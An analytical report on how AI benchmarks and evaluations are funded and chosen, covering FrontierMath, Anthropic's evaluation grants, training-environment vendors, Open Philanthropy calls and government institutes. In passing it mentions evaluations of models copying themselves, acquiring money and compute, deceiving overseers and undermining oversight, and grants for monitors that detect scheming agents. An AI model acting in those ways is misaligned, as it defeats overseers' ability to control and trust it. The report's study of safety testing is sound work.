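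The secrecy mattered because OpenAI used the benchmark to promote o3. OpenAI reported a score of just over 25%, while Epoch had reported less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, Fortune noted. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on the holdout set, which was still unfinished, The Decoder reported.

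None of this shows that o3's score was inflated. A holdout set can help settle such questions, because a model that has memorised the other answers should do worse on problems whose solutions its developer has never had. But 50 problems allow only a rough check, since a model that can solve a quarter of such problems will usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set that size by chance. The holdout would reveal a score that came mostly from memorised answers, but probably not an advantage of five percentage points.

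Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly and proactively. It kept working with OpenAI, which had commissioned another, harder set of problems.

OpenAI's influence on the choice of subject is less clear than its influence on access. Epoch had already decided that the field needed harder mathematics tests, and the pilot came before the 300-problem commission. OpenAI's money made a large version possible, but Epoch does not say how the other potential funders responded. If one of them would have paid for the same problems, OpenAI's involvement mainly affected who owned them and who could read them.

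### What Anthropic asked outsiders to build

On July 1, 2024, Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for money to build evaluations (date confirmed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks*, 2024). The invitation, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, is useful evidence because it ranks what the company wanted, which is rarely clear from finished tests.

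Anthropic put severe risks first, asking for tests of model abilities related to cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and of whether models could do AI research, copy themselves or acquire money and computing power. It also wanted tests of manipulation, deception and threats to national security. Most of these tests were tied to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic needed to tell when a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, so it was partly seeking tests it had already committed to using.

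SiliconANGLE described the programme as an attempt to prove that Anthropic's models were the best in the industry. That description fits the request for tens of thousands of difficult science questions and tasks. It doesn't fit the first group of priorities, because a high score on a test of a model's ability to build biological weapons is bad publicity and could require the company to add expensive safeguards.

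Further down, the invitation also covered two of the thinly tested subjects. Anthropic acknowledged that capability benchmarks often don't exist for most of the world's languages and said it would like to support multilingual ones. It also asked for tests of societal impacts, including discrimination, emotional attachment, over-reliance and economic effects. Each subject received a short paragraph, while cybersecurity and CBRN risks had detailed specifications. The list did not include reliability on ordinary tasks, meaning success every time.

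The advice to applicants also discouraged such tests. Anthropic wanted evaluations to be "sufficiently difficult", meaning relevant to its higher safety levels or to expert human performance. It preferred automated tests that were ready to run and, other things being equal, tests with 1,000 or 10,000 tasks over tests with 100. Checking whether a chatbot can copy an address correctly 500 times in a row would be cheap and automatic, but it would not meet the difficulty requirement. A three-year study of whether pupils come to depend on a chatbot would be almost impossible to automate.

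Anthropic allowed for exceptions to these preferences. It said that small, high-quality tests were also valuable, and it hoped to support regular uplift trials with thousands of participants. It also offered to pay for software that would let subject experts write evaluations without knowing how to code, which could reduce the bias towards subjects that programmers already understand.

Successful applicants could work directly with Anthropic's specialists to refine their tests. This might make a test much better, but it also gave Anthropic a say in the design after it had awarded the grant.

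Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a list of the programme's grants or the resulting tests. It may well have funded some tests, but without a list, outsiders can't tell whether the money followed the stated priorities or whether any went to the multilingual and societal proposals.

In August 2026 Anthropic took up part of the societal agenda by offering $5 million for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing, along with access to its models and technical support. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, reports that individual grants would typically be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams. Possible subjects include emotional dependence and whether a chatbot encourages users to keep talking when this is against their interests.

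The terms differ sharply from those of FrontierMath. Grantees must disclose the funding and release their evaluations for any developer to use, and Anthropic can't veto or delay their findings. But Anthropic chose the subject and will choose the recipients. It also published *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which advises applicants to define exactly what counts as a failure and to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Applications are open until September 21, 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

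Developers also support outside work through shared organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI developers, reported a round of grants in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The funded projects included automated testing for biosecurity risks, monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and an evaluation of AI-assisted cyber activity. These subjects overlap considerably with Anthropic's first priorities, although a fund dedicated to AI safety would probably choose such subjects whoever paid into it.

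### What developers can do that others can't

There is a good case for letting developers do much of the testing. They know how they trained a model and can examine it before release, when they can still change it in response to a bad result. They would have to run many tests even if nobody else read the results, to decide whether a model is ready and, in some places, to meet legal duties.

AI developers can also afford work that few other organisations would finance. A university department could hardly pay for the expert review that OpenAI's GDPval needed, and a company that sells accounting software would have little reason to test AI on the 43 other occupations GDPval covers. When a developer publishes such a benchmark, its competitors and critics can use it for free.

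Developers sometimes share tests that would otherwise stay internal. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety and misalignment evaluations on each other's public models and published the findings (OpenAI, 2025). Because each company was testing models it hadn't trained, it was harder for either to choose only the tests that suited its own products, but both still worked from the risks they already considered important.

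Records of how people use AI are another resource that outsiders can't easily replace, and they provide evidence that benchmarks can't. Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the testing organisation METR analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 through a system designed to protect privacy. The groups chose their own research questions, and Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse its models.

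Developers' control over access also gives them some control over what outsiders publish. In October 2026 six METR employees had offices at Anthropic and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with more limited access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

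## Commercial demand and the supply of coding and agent tests

AI developers buy tests as well as writing and commissioning them. They often buy from the companies that supply their training material, and they buy far more training material than tests. The skills developers want to train therefore affect which tests exist, and developers have good reason to train skills that customers will pay for.

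### Why code attracts money

Programming is a large paid use of AI. In 2026 Meta projected that it might spend up to $10 billion a year on models from its competitor Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models*. The spending surged at the start of the year, when Meta's engineers began heavily using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Meta may never spend that much, but a developer hoping for even a fraction of it from one customer will want to test and improve its model's programming.

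Code is also easy to mark. A verifiable task is one that a program can mark right or wrong without human judgment, and software companies produce such tasks in their ordinary work. A programmer who fixes a bug often adds a short test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A benchmark builder can turn this into a task for an AI system by restoring the old code, asking the system to repair it and running the programmer's test.

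Builders can automate most of this. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the coding benchmark SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate. The builders kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked before. Fewer than one in twenty candidates met these conditions, leaving 21,336 tasks. A lawyer's files also contain finished work, but they lack the pass-or-fail tests this method needs.

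Code that passes its tests isn't necessarily good. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter. One researcher told them that many solutions can pass the same tests while some are much better designed. Automated tests therefore measure only part of what programmers do.

### Selling a task for training and for testing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. The model works in an environment, such as a code project or a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a grader scores each attempt. A benchmark for agents needs the same parts but uses the scores only to measure the model.

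Suppose a vendor copies an accounting program, fills it with a bakery's invoices and writes a checker for the closing balance. A developer can let its model practise there thousands of times. The vendor can also hold back some tasks from practice and sell them as a test. It uses the same copied program, checker and hired accountants for both products.

Bespoke Labs, a start-up that builds environments for training and testing agents, raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Its backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Public code is also used for both training and testing. Kourabi and Patel note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, which also supplied the tasks in SWE-rebench.

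An employee of one vendor told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. If that ratio held across the market, benchmarks would make up 5% to 9% of requests.

Training also favours tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model. A model learns nothing from a task if its attempts all fail or all succeed, because the developer has no better and worse attempts to compare. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once success reached about 70%. A task that a model completes 97 times in 100 has little training value, although the three failures may matter a lot to a customer. This market therefore does little to fund tests of everyday reliability.

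Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while a detailed copy of a product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Developers pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive use.

Those extra sales cost the vendor almost nothing, as ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains. The vendor Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80% to 90% on data it sells to several customers, according to an unnamed source in a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia. Vendors can therefore earn more by choosing subjects that many developers want. A coding environment might have ten buyers, while an environment for handling insurance claims in Swahili might have one, even if both cost the same to build.

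ChinaTalk, relying partly on unnamed sources, also reports that Chinese developers buy the same environments as American developers because they already know that the product works. It estimates American vendors' sales of data to Chinese developers at roughly half a billion dollars. When developers copy each other's purchases, they train their models on the same skills, and the second buyer is less likely to choose a subject that the first ignored.

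### The vendors and their benchmarks

Estimates of spending on environments vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, a figure that Barber and Denain repeat. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year, and still calls the company the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments. Both figures could be right, since the first is for a possible future budget and the second is for contracts signed in 2025. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, which gives it a reason to describe the market as large, so its low estimate is somewhat more credible.

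The analysts Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on data of all kinds. They say OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies of websites, which at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars or more. They rank coding environments as the most sought after, and believe that some buyers acquire failed start-ups just to get their private code.

Some companies that sell training material also publish benchmarks. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and mark tasks, built APEX-Agents. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models, according to a financial document seen by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's chief executive later claimed revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, but contractors reportedly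 receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

Scale AI, another vendor, helped build the Remote Labor Index. Kourabi and Patel put its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. After Meta took a large stake in Scale in 2025, several competing developers mostly stopped hiring the company because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were buying. Scale still produces evaluations. In an interview for Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), its head of product for agents said that more than half of its training work involves reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge AI, a competitor, earns close to $1 billion a year. Most of the money at all three companies probably comes from training data,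 so their revenues are a poor guide to spending on tests.

A public benchmark can help a vendor sell that data. When a model fails at the corporate-law tasks in APEX-Agents, its developer learns that the model has a weakness and that Mercor has lawyers who can write material to fix it. The benchmark may still be accurate, but a vendor hoping for such sales will choose hard subjects in which it can supply experts and developers will pay for improvement.

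### Rankings as a business

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a free website where visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. AI developers and other companies pay for more detailed evaluations, a service that began in September 2025 and reached an annualised $30 million by December, according to a press release from LMArena (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this figure had reached $100 million by June. Part of Arena's income therefore comes from companies whose models it ranks. It advertises its paid service for "economically valuable" fields, including software engineering, law and medicine.

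Visitors to LMArena's free website can ask about subjects that no one has paid to test, such as goat farming. LMArena reported more than 60 million conversations a month from users in 150 countries. But a vote only records which answer the visitor preferred, and someone who asks a medical question often can't tell which of two confidently worded answers is correct.

A ranking service can also widen the use of another organization's benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of OpenAI's GDPval on the tasks OpenAI made public. It uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare the answers, which avoids the cost of human experts.

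### From code to office work

Demand began with mathematics and programming but has widened. Barber and Denain identify office work as a major growth area, with tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. One vendor's founder told them that developers concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Kourabi and Patel say spending on photography, music and design has also increased.

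Three public benchmarks reflect this wider interest. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reviewed them in February.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety (a non-profit) and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Work included | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Freelance design, video, audio and similar projects | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
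| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Marking | Experts compare AI and human work | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI model checks a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The builders presumably bore most of the costs, but Brand and Burnham give only one price, the average of $41 that freelancers received for each old project they supplied to the Remote Labor Index. The original clients had paid about $600 for the work. Buying finished projects is much cheaper than commissioning new ones, but it limits the benchmark to work that people already sell online.

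Money influenced the choice of work in all three benchmarks. OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, Mercor chose three highly paid professions, and the Remote Labor Index uses jobs for which clients had paid. Choosing work this way improves coverage of law, which Wang and colleagues found almost absent from agent benchmarks, but does much less to cover low-paid work or useful tasks that people do without pay.

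All three benchmarks also favour self-contained tasks. The system receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one set of results. It can't ask the client a question or rely on experience of how the company works. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise, but they argue that even very high scores wouldn't show that it could take over a whole job.

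Keeping tasks this simple has practical advantages. If a client answered questions during the test, every model would need equally helpful answers for the scores to be comparable. Real company files contain private information, so builders have to clean them or invent substitutes. Tasks that depend on the outside world also go out of date. More than half of GDPval's tasks require research on the live web, and by February two of the public ones relied on pages that no longer worked. About 5% were written as if a period that has since passed were still in the future, so a model could look up what had happened instead of predicting it.

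Test builders can make tasks messier while still controlling the conditions. APEX-Agents, for example, gives the agent duplicate files and unrelated projects but no web access. Barber and Denain also found growing interest in environments where an agent talks with a user over several turns, so the preference for self-contained tasks may weaken as vendors learn to build such environments well.

### Starting from what workers want

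*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tasks that workers would like to hand over. It draws on a survey described in Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, in which 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated how much they wanted AI to automate particular tasks in their jobs. The average rating was favourable for 46.1% of the 844 tasks.

The tasks for reporters show the difference. Reporters particularly wanted help with checking facts against source material, so in one JobBench task an agent compares several years of water-quality records with official limits and identifies communities at risk. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues use for comparison, the agent starts with sources already gathered and edits them into an article.

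Wages and ease of grading still influenced JobBench. Li and colleagues kept occupations whose workers rated automation above 3 out of 5 on average, then ranked them by total wages to select 35. They also dropped duties that a computer can't perform or a grader can't assess, even if workers want them automated.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on the main set of JobBench tasks and 83.0% on GDPval. The gap doesn't show how much worse AI is at the work people want to delegate, because the two benchmarks are scored differently. The GDPval score is the share of tasks on which experts judged the model's work at least as good as a professional's. The JobBench score is a weighted share of chains of criteria, and a model gets nothing for a chain if it misses one step. Li and colleagues also made an easier set for the same occupations, with fewer conflicting files and no need for web research. Scores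 on it were 26 to 31 points higher, so much of the difficulty must come from how they built the tasks rather than from what workers wanted to delegate.

JobBench's funders seem to have given its researchers, most of them at universities, considerable freedom in choosing what to measure. The funders included a US National Science Foundation institute for AI in cybersecurity, the research offices of the Navy and Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security, and IBM. None of them has an obvious interest in what reporters would like to delegate.

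### Whether the market measures what users value

A defender of the market could argue that AI is tested heavily on coding because people find coding ability useful, and some evidence supports a version of this argument. Li and colleagues matched 2,932 research papers on AI agents and 2,089 AI start-ups to the 35 occupations in JobBench. Computer and information research had a 20.5 percentage point larger share of attention among the papers than among the start-ups, which gave more attention to customer service and financial management. Start-ups may therefore spread their attention more widely than researchers do. But the start-ups sell products, not tests, and a language model did the matching, so it may have counted papers about AI as computer research regardless of which job they were meant to help with.

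Spending is also an imperfect measure of value. Meta employees competed on internal leaderboards to use Anthropic's models the most, until costs rose and the company removed the leaderboards. Some of that use must have had little value.

The buyer of a system is often not its user, so an employer may buy software to automate a task that its staff enjoy. Stanford SALT Lab found that 41.0% of its matches between start-ups and work tasks fell in areas where workers had little desire for automation, and presents this as a mismatch. But workers viewed automation favourably for only 46.1% of tasks. If the lab used the same cut-off for both figures, start-ups spread evenly across all tasks would have had about 54% of their matches in the unwanted areas, a larger share than the lab found.

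People who pay nothing have even less influence over which tests get built. A parent who asks a free chatbot about a child's fever may value a correct answer more than a programmer values a finished script, but only the programmer's employer is paying. A market can therefore respond closely to its customers and still provide few tests of how well chatbots answer questions like the parent's.

Public benchmarks are also a poor record of what paying customers test. Exclusive contracts keep environments out of public view, and Barber and Denain report that some developers build their own partly to keep their training priorities secret. A bank that tests whether an assistant answers a question the same way every day has no reason to publish the result. Private testing could therefore be broader than the public record, but outsiders can't use it to compare models.

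More of the demand for this testing may come from outside the AI industry in future. In material written to attract investors, Mercor names the bank Citi among its customers and forecasts that by 2028 it will earn more revenue from start-ups and large companies than from the developers of general-purpose models. If the forecast is right, buyers will pay for tests in many more kinds of work, and they may well keep most of the results private.

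## Safety philanthropy, government institutes and tests for severe risks

Commercial demand explains little of the testing for severe risks, since lawful customers aren't looking to buy a model that can help make nerve gas. Much of the support for these tests comes from governments, donors who fear a catastrophe, and developers that have promised to watch for dangerous abilities in their own models. These funders have different reasons from a company that buys coding tests, but much of their money pays for similar tasks.

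### Why early warning needs its own tests

People who worry about rare and severe harms pay for tests that look for the abilities a model would need to cause them, because waiting for the harm to happen is too dangerous. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, for example, the first clear evidence could be an outbreak. The tests usually cover cyberattacks, help with weapons, autonomy (working for long periods without human help) and deception of a model's overseers.

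Funders who fear attacks care most about what a model can do at its best, and less about how consistently it does it, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network on one attempt in ten. If a criminal runs it 50 times and the attempts are independent, the probability of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The same success rate would make an agent useless for office work such as processing invoices.

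Developers' safety commitments add to the demand for tests. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees to take a step such as pausing training or tightening security if its model reaches a certain level of ability. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Such commitments, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, need tests that show when a model has reached the specified level of ability.

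### The two calls of November 2023

Coefficient Giving is a large American grant-maker that was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who also started the foundation Good Ventures. On November 10, 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced one call to fund benchmarks of AI agents and another to fund studies of how language models might affect the world over the next few years.

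Open Philanthropy presented the agent call as a way to settle a disagreement among experts. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks couldn't help settle this. In an earlier forecasting tournament, worried and sceptical experts had made the same predictions about scores on exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, so the scores would match what both sides expected and change nobody's mind.

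The funder wanted tests that could show whether agents would soon be able to replace people in professions with many workers, cause destruction on a huge scale, or greatly speed up research, especially on AI itself. Of these, only destruction on a huge scale is a severe risk in the ordinary sense. A test of whether an agent can do an accountant's job fitted the call as well as a test of hacking did.

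Applicants had to build a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by acting on something outside itself, such as a computer or the internet, and then report how at least one agent performed. Grants would typically run from $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, including the cost of compute. The funder gave priority to what it called the "three Cs":

- Construct validity means that the score reflects what the test claims to measure. In practice this favoured tasks from real professions over games.
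- Consequential tasks are ones that would matter if an agent could do them. The hardest should take an expert in a common and well-paid profession at least a few hours.
- A continuous scale lets scores rise gradually as agents improve. A benchmark could give partial credit, for example, so that agents don't jump from near zero to near perfect with no warning in between.

To get these qualities, Open Philanthropy was willing to accept drawbacks that benchmark builders usually try to avoid: tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run, human marking, results that vary from run to run, and benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks. If coding tests are so common mainly because a program can mark them cheaply, a funder that offers to pay for human judgment should attract proposals on other subjects.

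The call's long list of exclusions included tests of fairness or ethics, tests of whether an agent refuses harmful requests, and tests in which a model simply answers a question. The call also ruled out projects that apply AI to good causes, giving better translation for low-resource languages as an example. That exclusion concerned building products, so it doesn't show that the funder objected to measuring how well models handle those languages. But many language tests ask for a single answer, so the requirement to test agents would have excluded them anyway.

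Open Philanthropy's companion call, *Request for Proposals*, covered studies of social effects. It suggested randomised trials of whether AI makes workers more productive, public polls, interviews with companies that use agents, and collections of real cases. It closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. By comparison, grants under the agent call totalled $25 million.

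Without a count of the applications, the smaller total could mean that the funder cared less about social effects or that it received fewer good ideas for studying them. The funder had warned that proposals to the broader call would vary more in how well they served its priorities, and that it would reject more of them.

### Where the $25 million went

Open Philanthropy announced the $25 million total when it closed the agent call in July 2024. Public records account for most of it. Grant pages from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and a copy of one record in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, list 17 grants worth $19.5 million. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* (2025) adds a follow-up grant of $265,000, which brings the sum to $19.8 million. The remaining $5 million or so may have gone to projects with less visible records.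 Three of the 17 grants have award dates after July 2024, so the original total may not include them and the gap may be wider.

The table sorts the 17 grants by subject.

| What the tests cover | Grants | Total | Share of traced money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 5 | $7.94 million | 41% |
| AI and machine-learning research | 5 | $3.95 million | 20% |
| Biology research | 1 | $2.95 million | 15% |
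| Software engineering and data science | 3 | $2.30 million | 12% |
| Scientific research in general | 1 | $1.70 million | 9% |
| Web-based office work | 1 | $0.55 million | 3% |
| Attacks that defeat published defences | 1 | $0.13 million | 1% |

All but three of the grants went to subjects that depend heavily on computing, and those subjects received about 73% of the traced money. Even if every untraced dollar went elsewhere, they would still have received about 57% of the $25 million. The donors' fears therefore favored the same subjects as commercial demand. A software company's test of whether an agent can write a payroll program and a safety funder's test of whether it can break into one both have the agent work with code in a terminal. Both would probably count as computing in the tallies by Wang and colleagues.

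The funder's interest in professions with many workers produced much less. Of the 17 grants, only the one for office work covers managers or accountants, and none covers law, teaching or sales. The offer to pay for human marking evidently didn't attract many successful proposals from outside computing. Most people who knew how to build agent benchmarks in 2023 were computer scientists, and they may have proposed what they knew.

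### What two of the grants added

Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* (2024) records a grant of $1,045,620 in May 2024 to a team led by Karthik Narasimhan. Narasimhan had already helped create SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real problems in public software projects. The team released it in October 2023, a month before the call for proposals opened and seven months before the award, so the grant can't have paid for the original benchmark.

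The money may have paid for later versions such as SWE-bench Multimodal, which Narasimhan and colleagues published in October 2024. Its problems include images, like screenshots. The date and subject fit, but the grant record doesn't list a finished product, so the link is a guess. Some of the money could equally have gone to staff, running new models or work that never became a separate benchmark.

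Somebody would very likely have paid for more coding tests even without Open Philanthropy. By the time of the award, SWE-bench was well known, and AI developers had strong reasons to improve it themselves. OpenAI released its own checked version, SWE-bench Verified, three months later. The grant may have changed who built the tests, and whether outsiders could use them freely, more than how much coding got tested.

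Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 in March 2024 for tests based on web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* (2024). Graham Neubig led the project. In 2023, his group had helped create WebArena, a test with tasks such as cancelling an order or finding a café near a library. In its call for proposals, the funder had described tests like WebArena as realistic but much too limited to show whether agents could do important work.

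The grant likely led to TheAgentCompany, which Neubig and colleagues published in December 2024. It places an agent in a simulated software company with jobs for engineers, managers and finance staff, which closely matches the grant's description. The grant probably broadened testing more than Princeton's larger one did, because tests of office work had fewer other funders in early 2024. OpenAI's GDPval didn't appear until 2025. Even so, a software company is a setting that computer scientists know well.

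### The 2025 call narrows to catastrophe

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy opened another funding call, on capability evaluations. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and accepted applications until April 1. The call covered new benchmarks, research on how to test well, and ways to give outside testers safe access to models.

Coefficient Giving now required new benchmarks to relate directly to global catastrophic risk, meaning harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. It was particularly interested in four abilities: doing AI research, mastering unfamiliar and hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and carrying out cyberattacks. It would consider others if applicants could explain how they might lead to a catastrophe. It preferred tests of hacking to tests of general coding ability, which it saw as an early step towards the danger. A second coding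 benchmark like Princeton's would therefore have had a much weaker case for funding in 2025 than in 2023.

Biological weapons are missing from the four, although they are among the most familiar AI risks. The funder treated skill at AI research partly as a proxy for skill at dangerous research in biology or chemistry. It expected models to become good at AI research before other kinds, because software experiments give quick results and need little physical work. A model that could automate AI research might then be close to automating the dangerous research too. As a result, still more money goes to tests that involve computing, even when the feared harm would come from laboratory work.

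The funder also asked for very hard tasks that would challenge leading human experts and take them days or longer. It hoped for tests that could "rule in" a risk. If a model fails an easy hacking test, that helps rule out danger, but passing it proves little, since a student might pass too. Passing a test as hard as a real attack on a well-defended company would be strong evidence that the model is dangerous.

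According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025), a team led by Dawn Song received $3,390,000 over three years to test AI systems on every stage of a cyberattack. That grant is larger than the entire companion call on real-world impacts. Together with the earlier grants, it brings the traced spending on cyberattack benchmarks to about $11.6 million.

Funders return to the same subject partly because models improve until the existing tests are too easy. Coefficient Giving noted that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten humans in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that the 2023 call had helped pay for. A funder that relies on a test for early warning has to replace it when models start to pass. Spending can therefore stay concentrated on a few dangers for years without anyone reconsidering whether those dangers matter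 most.

The outcome also depended on what researchers wanted to propose, even though the funder had clear priorities and a large budget. *Evals projects I'd like to see*, written by a member of the funder's staff a week before the deadline, reports many strong proposals for benchmarks of catastrophic risk. The post encourages more applications on the science of testing and on access for outside testers, the topic that excited its writer most.

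### Whether the grants speed up what they are meant to watch

A benchmark can be as useful to developers as to people watching for risks, because it gives developers a clear target and its tasks and scoring programs can serve as training material. Some of the grantees also had reasons to make agents better. Neubig co-founded a company that builds coding agents, and Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* (2024) describes the recipient of the largest grant from the 2023 call as an organisation whose mission is to build AI systems that do science. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reasonably object to a safety charity funding these benchmarks.

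Open Philanthropy said in its call that the argument was plausible but that the benefits were greater. It would not fund projects whose main purpose was to design better agents, though it accepted that grantees might improve agents a little while finding out what existing models could do.

Before opening the calls, Ajeya Cotra, who led them, also sent a survey to 47 senior people working to reduce extreme risks from AI, to find out whether most of them would try to stop the plan. Thirty replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Asked for their first instinct, 11 of the 30 said they felt torn.

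The survey is decent evidence that the funder wasn't acting against the wishes of its own field, but it is weak evidence about acceleration, because Cotra chose the people, more than a third didn't answer, and those who did were giving opinions about something nobody had measured. Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", raised a separate concern that tests would create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a model failed them.

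If companies would have built equally good coding benchmarks anyway, the Princeton grant did little to speed up AI, but it also provided little additional warning. The objection that such grants speed up AI is strongest for difficult tests on subjects with few other backers, which are also the tests that add most to public knowledge. The funder still regarded the problem as unsolved in early 2025, when it used its new call to ask for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into targets for developers.

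### Who pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards from leading developers back to the organisations that ran them and, where possible, to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help test. Their funding comes from a small group of charities, companies and governments. With so few evaluators and funders, some overlap would occur by chance, but the funding is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. This comparison doesn't show why. Funders may have copied one another, or they may have independently picked the few groups able to do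 the work.

The study counts each evaluation once, however much work it took, so 68% of the evaluations may not represent 68% of the effort. It can include only disclosed funding and tests that developers chose to report.

Different kinds of funder can pay the same benchmark developer. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Office and METR among its paying clients. METR, itself an evaluator, hired Epoch AI to build a software engineering benchmark. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* also records $4,132,488 over two years from Open Philanthropy.

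A funder that gives general support of this kind leaves the choice of projects to the recipient, but it can still support years of work on the risks that concern it by choosing a group that shares those concerns. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2024)* records $1,680,000 for a group that studies how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion could contribute to a catastrophe. None of the 17 traced benchmark grants focuses on deception or persuasion, so counting only those grants would miss the funder's interest in these two risks.

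Funders and evaluators also have close personal ties. METR began as a team inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who is married to Cotra. Open Philanthropy disclosed this connection when it cited METR's tasks as a good example for applicants. The disclosure was proper, and METR's tasks may well have been the best model available. But when funders, evaluators and advisers in a small field know each other well, they are likely to agree on which dangers matter and less likely to notice the ones they have missed.

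### Government institutes

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't depend on a developer's fees or a donor's views, but it has tested much the same abilities as evaluators that do. In a May 2024 report, AISI (2024) examined whether five publicly available language models could assist cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that people could misuse, and could act as agents.

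Governments have their own reasons to focus on severe risks. Protecting the public from attack is a basic duty of the state, and officials can use secret information about weapons that universities can't obtain. A security institute also has a different job from a health ministry, which might prefer to know how often chatbots give bad medical advice.

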